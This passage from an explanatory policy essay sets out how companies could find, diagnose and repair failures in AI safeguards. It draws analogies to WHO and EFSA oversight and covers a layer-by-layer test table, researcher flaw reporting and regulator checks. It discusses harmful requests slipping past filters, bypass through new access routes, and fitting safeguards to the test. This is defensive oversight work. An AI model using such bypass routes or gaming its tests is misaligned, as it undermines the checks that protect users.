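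Many outsiders who find a flaw risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if they report it, because companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies protect good-faith researchers from both. The next year a group led by Longpre called for standard reports of flaws and a central body to pass them to every affected developer. Sharing the reports would help because a request that gets past one company's safeguards may also get past another's. Each report should stay confidential until the companies have had time to respond, since it may contain working instructions for misuse. But that period needs a limit, or a company could use confidentiality to postpone the repair.

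### From alarm to repair

AI safeguards could follow a sequence similar to WHO's. No published standard sets out the steps below in this form. The company would have to write them down before the first round of testing, along with a deadline for each and the name of the person who can restrict the system.

When the leaks reach the alarm level, the first step is a retest. The tester checks the scoring, runs the reference version to rule out a fault in the test, and sends the same requests again. This can take less than a day. If the second run passes, the tester records both results, because repeated near misses may indicate a slow decline. For the most dangerous subjects, one confirmed harmful answer should be enough to restrict the system without waiting for a second run.

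The next step is to find the layer that failed. Switching off one safeguard to test another is like using PBO to disable a mosquito's enzymes. Suppose the company tests each layer separately with a set of 200 requests and gets the following results.

| Layer tested alone | Requests missed last month | Requests missed this month |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 6 | 60 |
| Model's own refusals | 20 | 20 |

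If the two layers fail independently, the whole system would be expected to let through fewer than one harmful request last month and about six this month. The model has not changed, so retraining it would be the wrong fix. The company should check the filter's threshold and recent updates, and whether the filter was running. If neither layer had changed, the fault might lie in how they are connected, such as a new access route that bypasses the filter.

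The company should limit the damage before it has a full diagnosis. Unlike a malaria programme, it can bring back the version that worked last month. If that is impossible, it can tighten the filter, block the affected subject, or close one access route or type of account. Each of these restrictions may also block harmless requests, so the company should measure over-refusal while a restriction is in place and use the narrowest one that brings the leak rate back below the alarm level. A leak about petty fraud might justify a tighter filter, while one about a dangerous weapon could justify taking the model offline.

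The repair has to fix the cause, not just block the requests that got through. After the repair, the tester sends the original set, fresh requests on the same subjects, and harmless requests. The fresh requests help the tester see whether the company has fitted the safeguard to the test, and the harmless ones whether it has made the system stricter about everything. The restriction should end only when the repaired system passes on the fresh requests as well as the original set.

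Finally, the company should send the regulator the results of both tests, the diagnosis and the evidence for the repair. An outside tester should then repeat the test with requests the company has not seen, and the regulator needs the power to keep the restriction in place if the safeguard fails that test. EFSA has no such power over MON 810, and some of its recommendations have gone unanswered for years.
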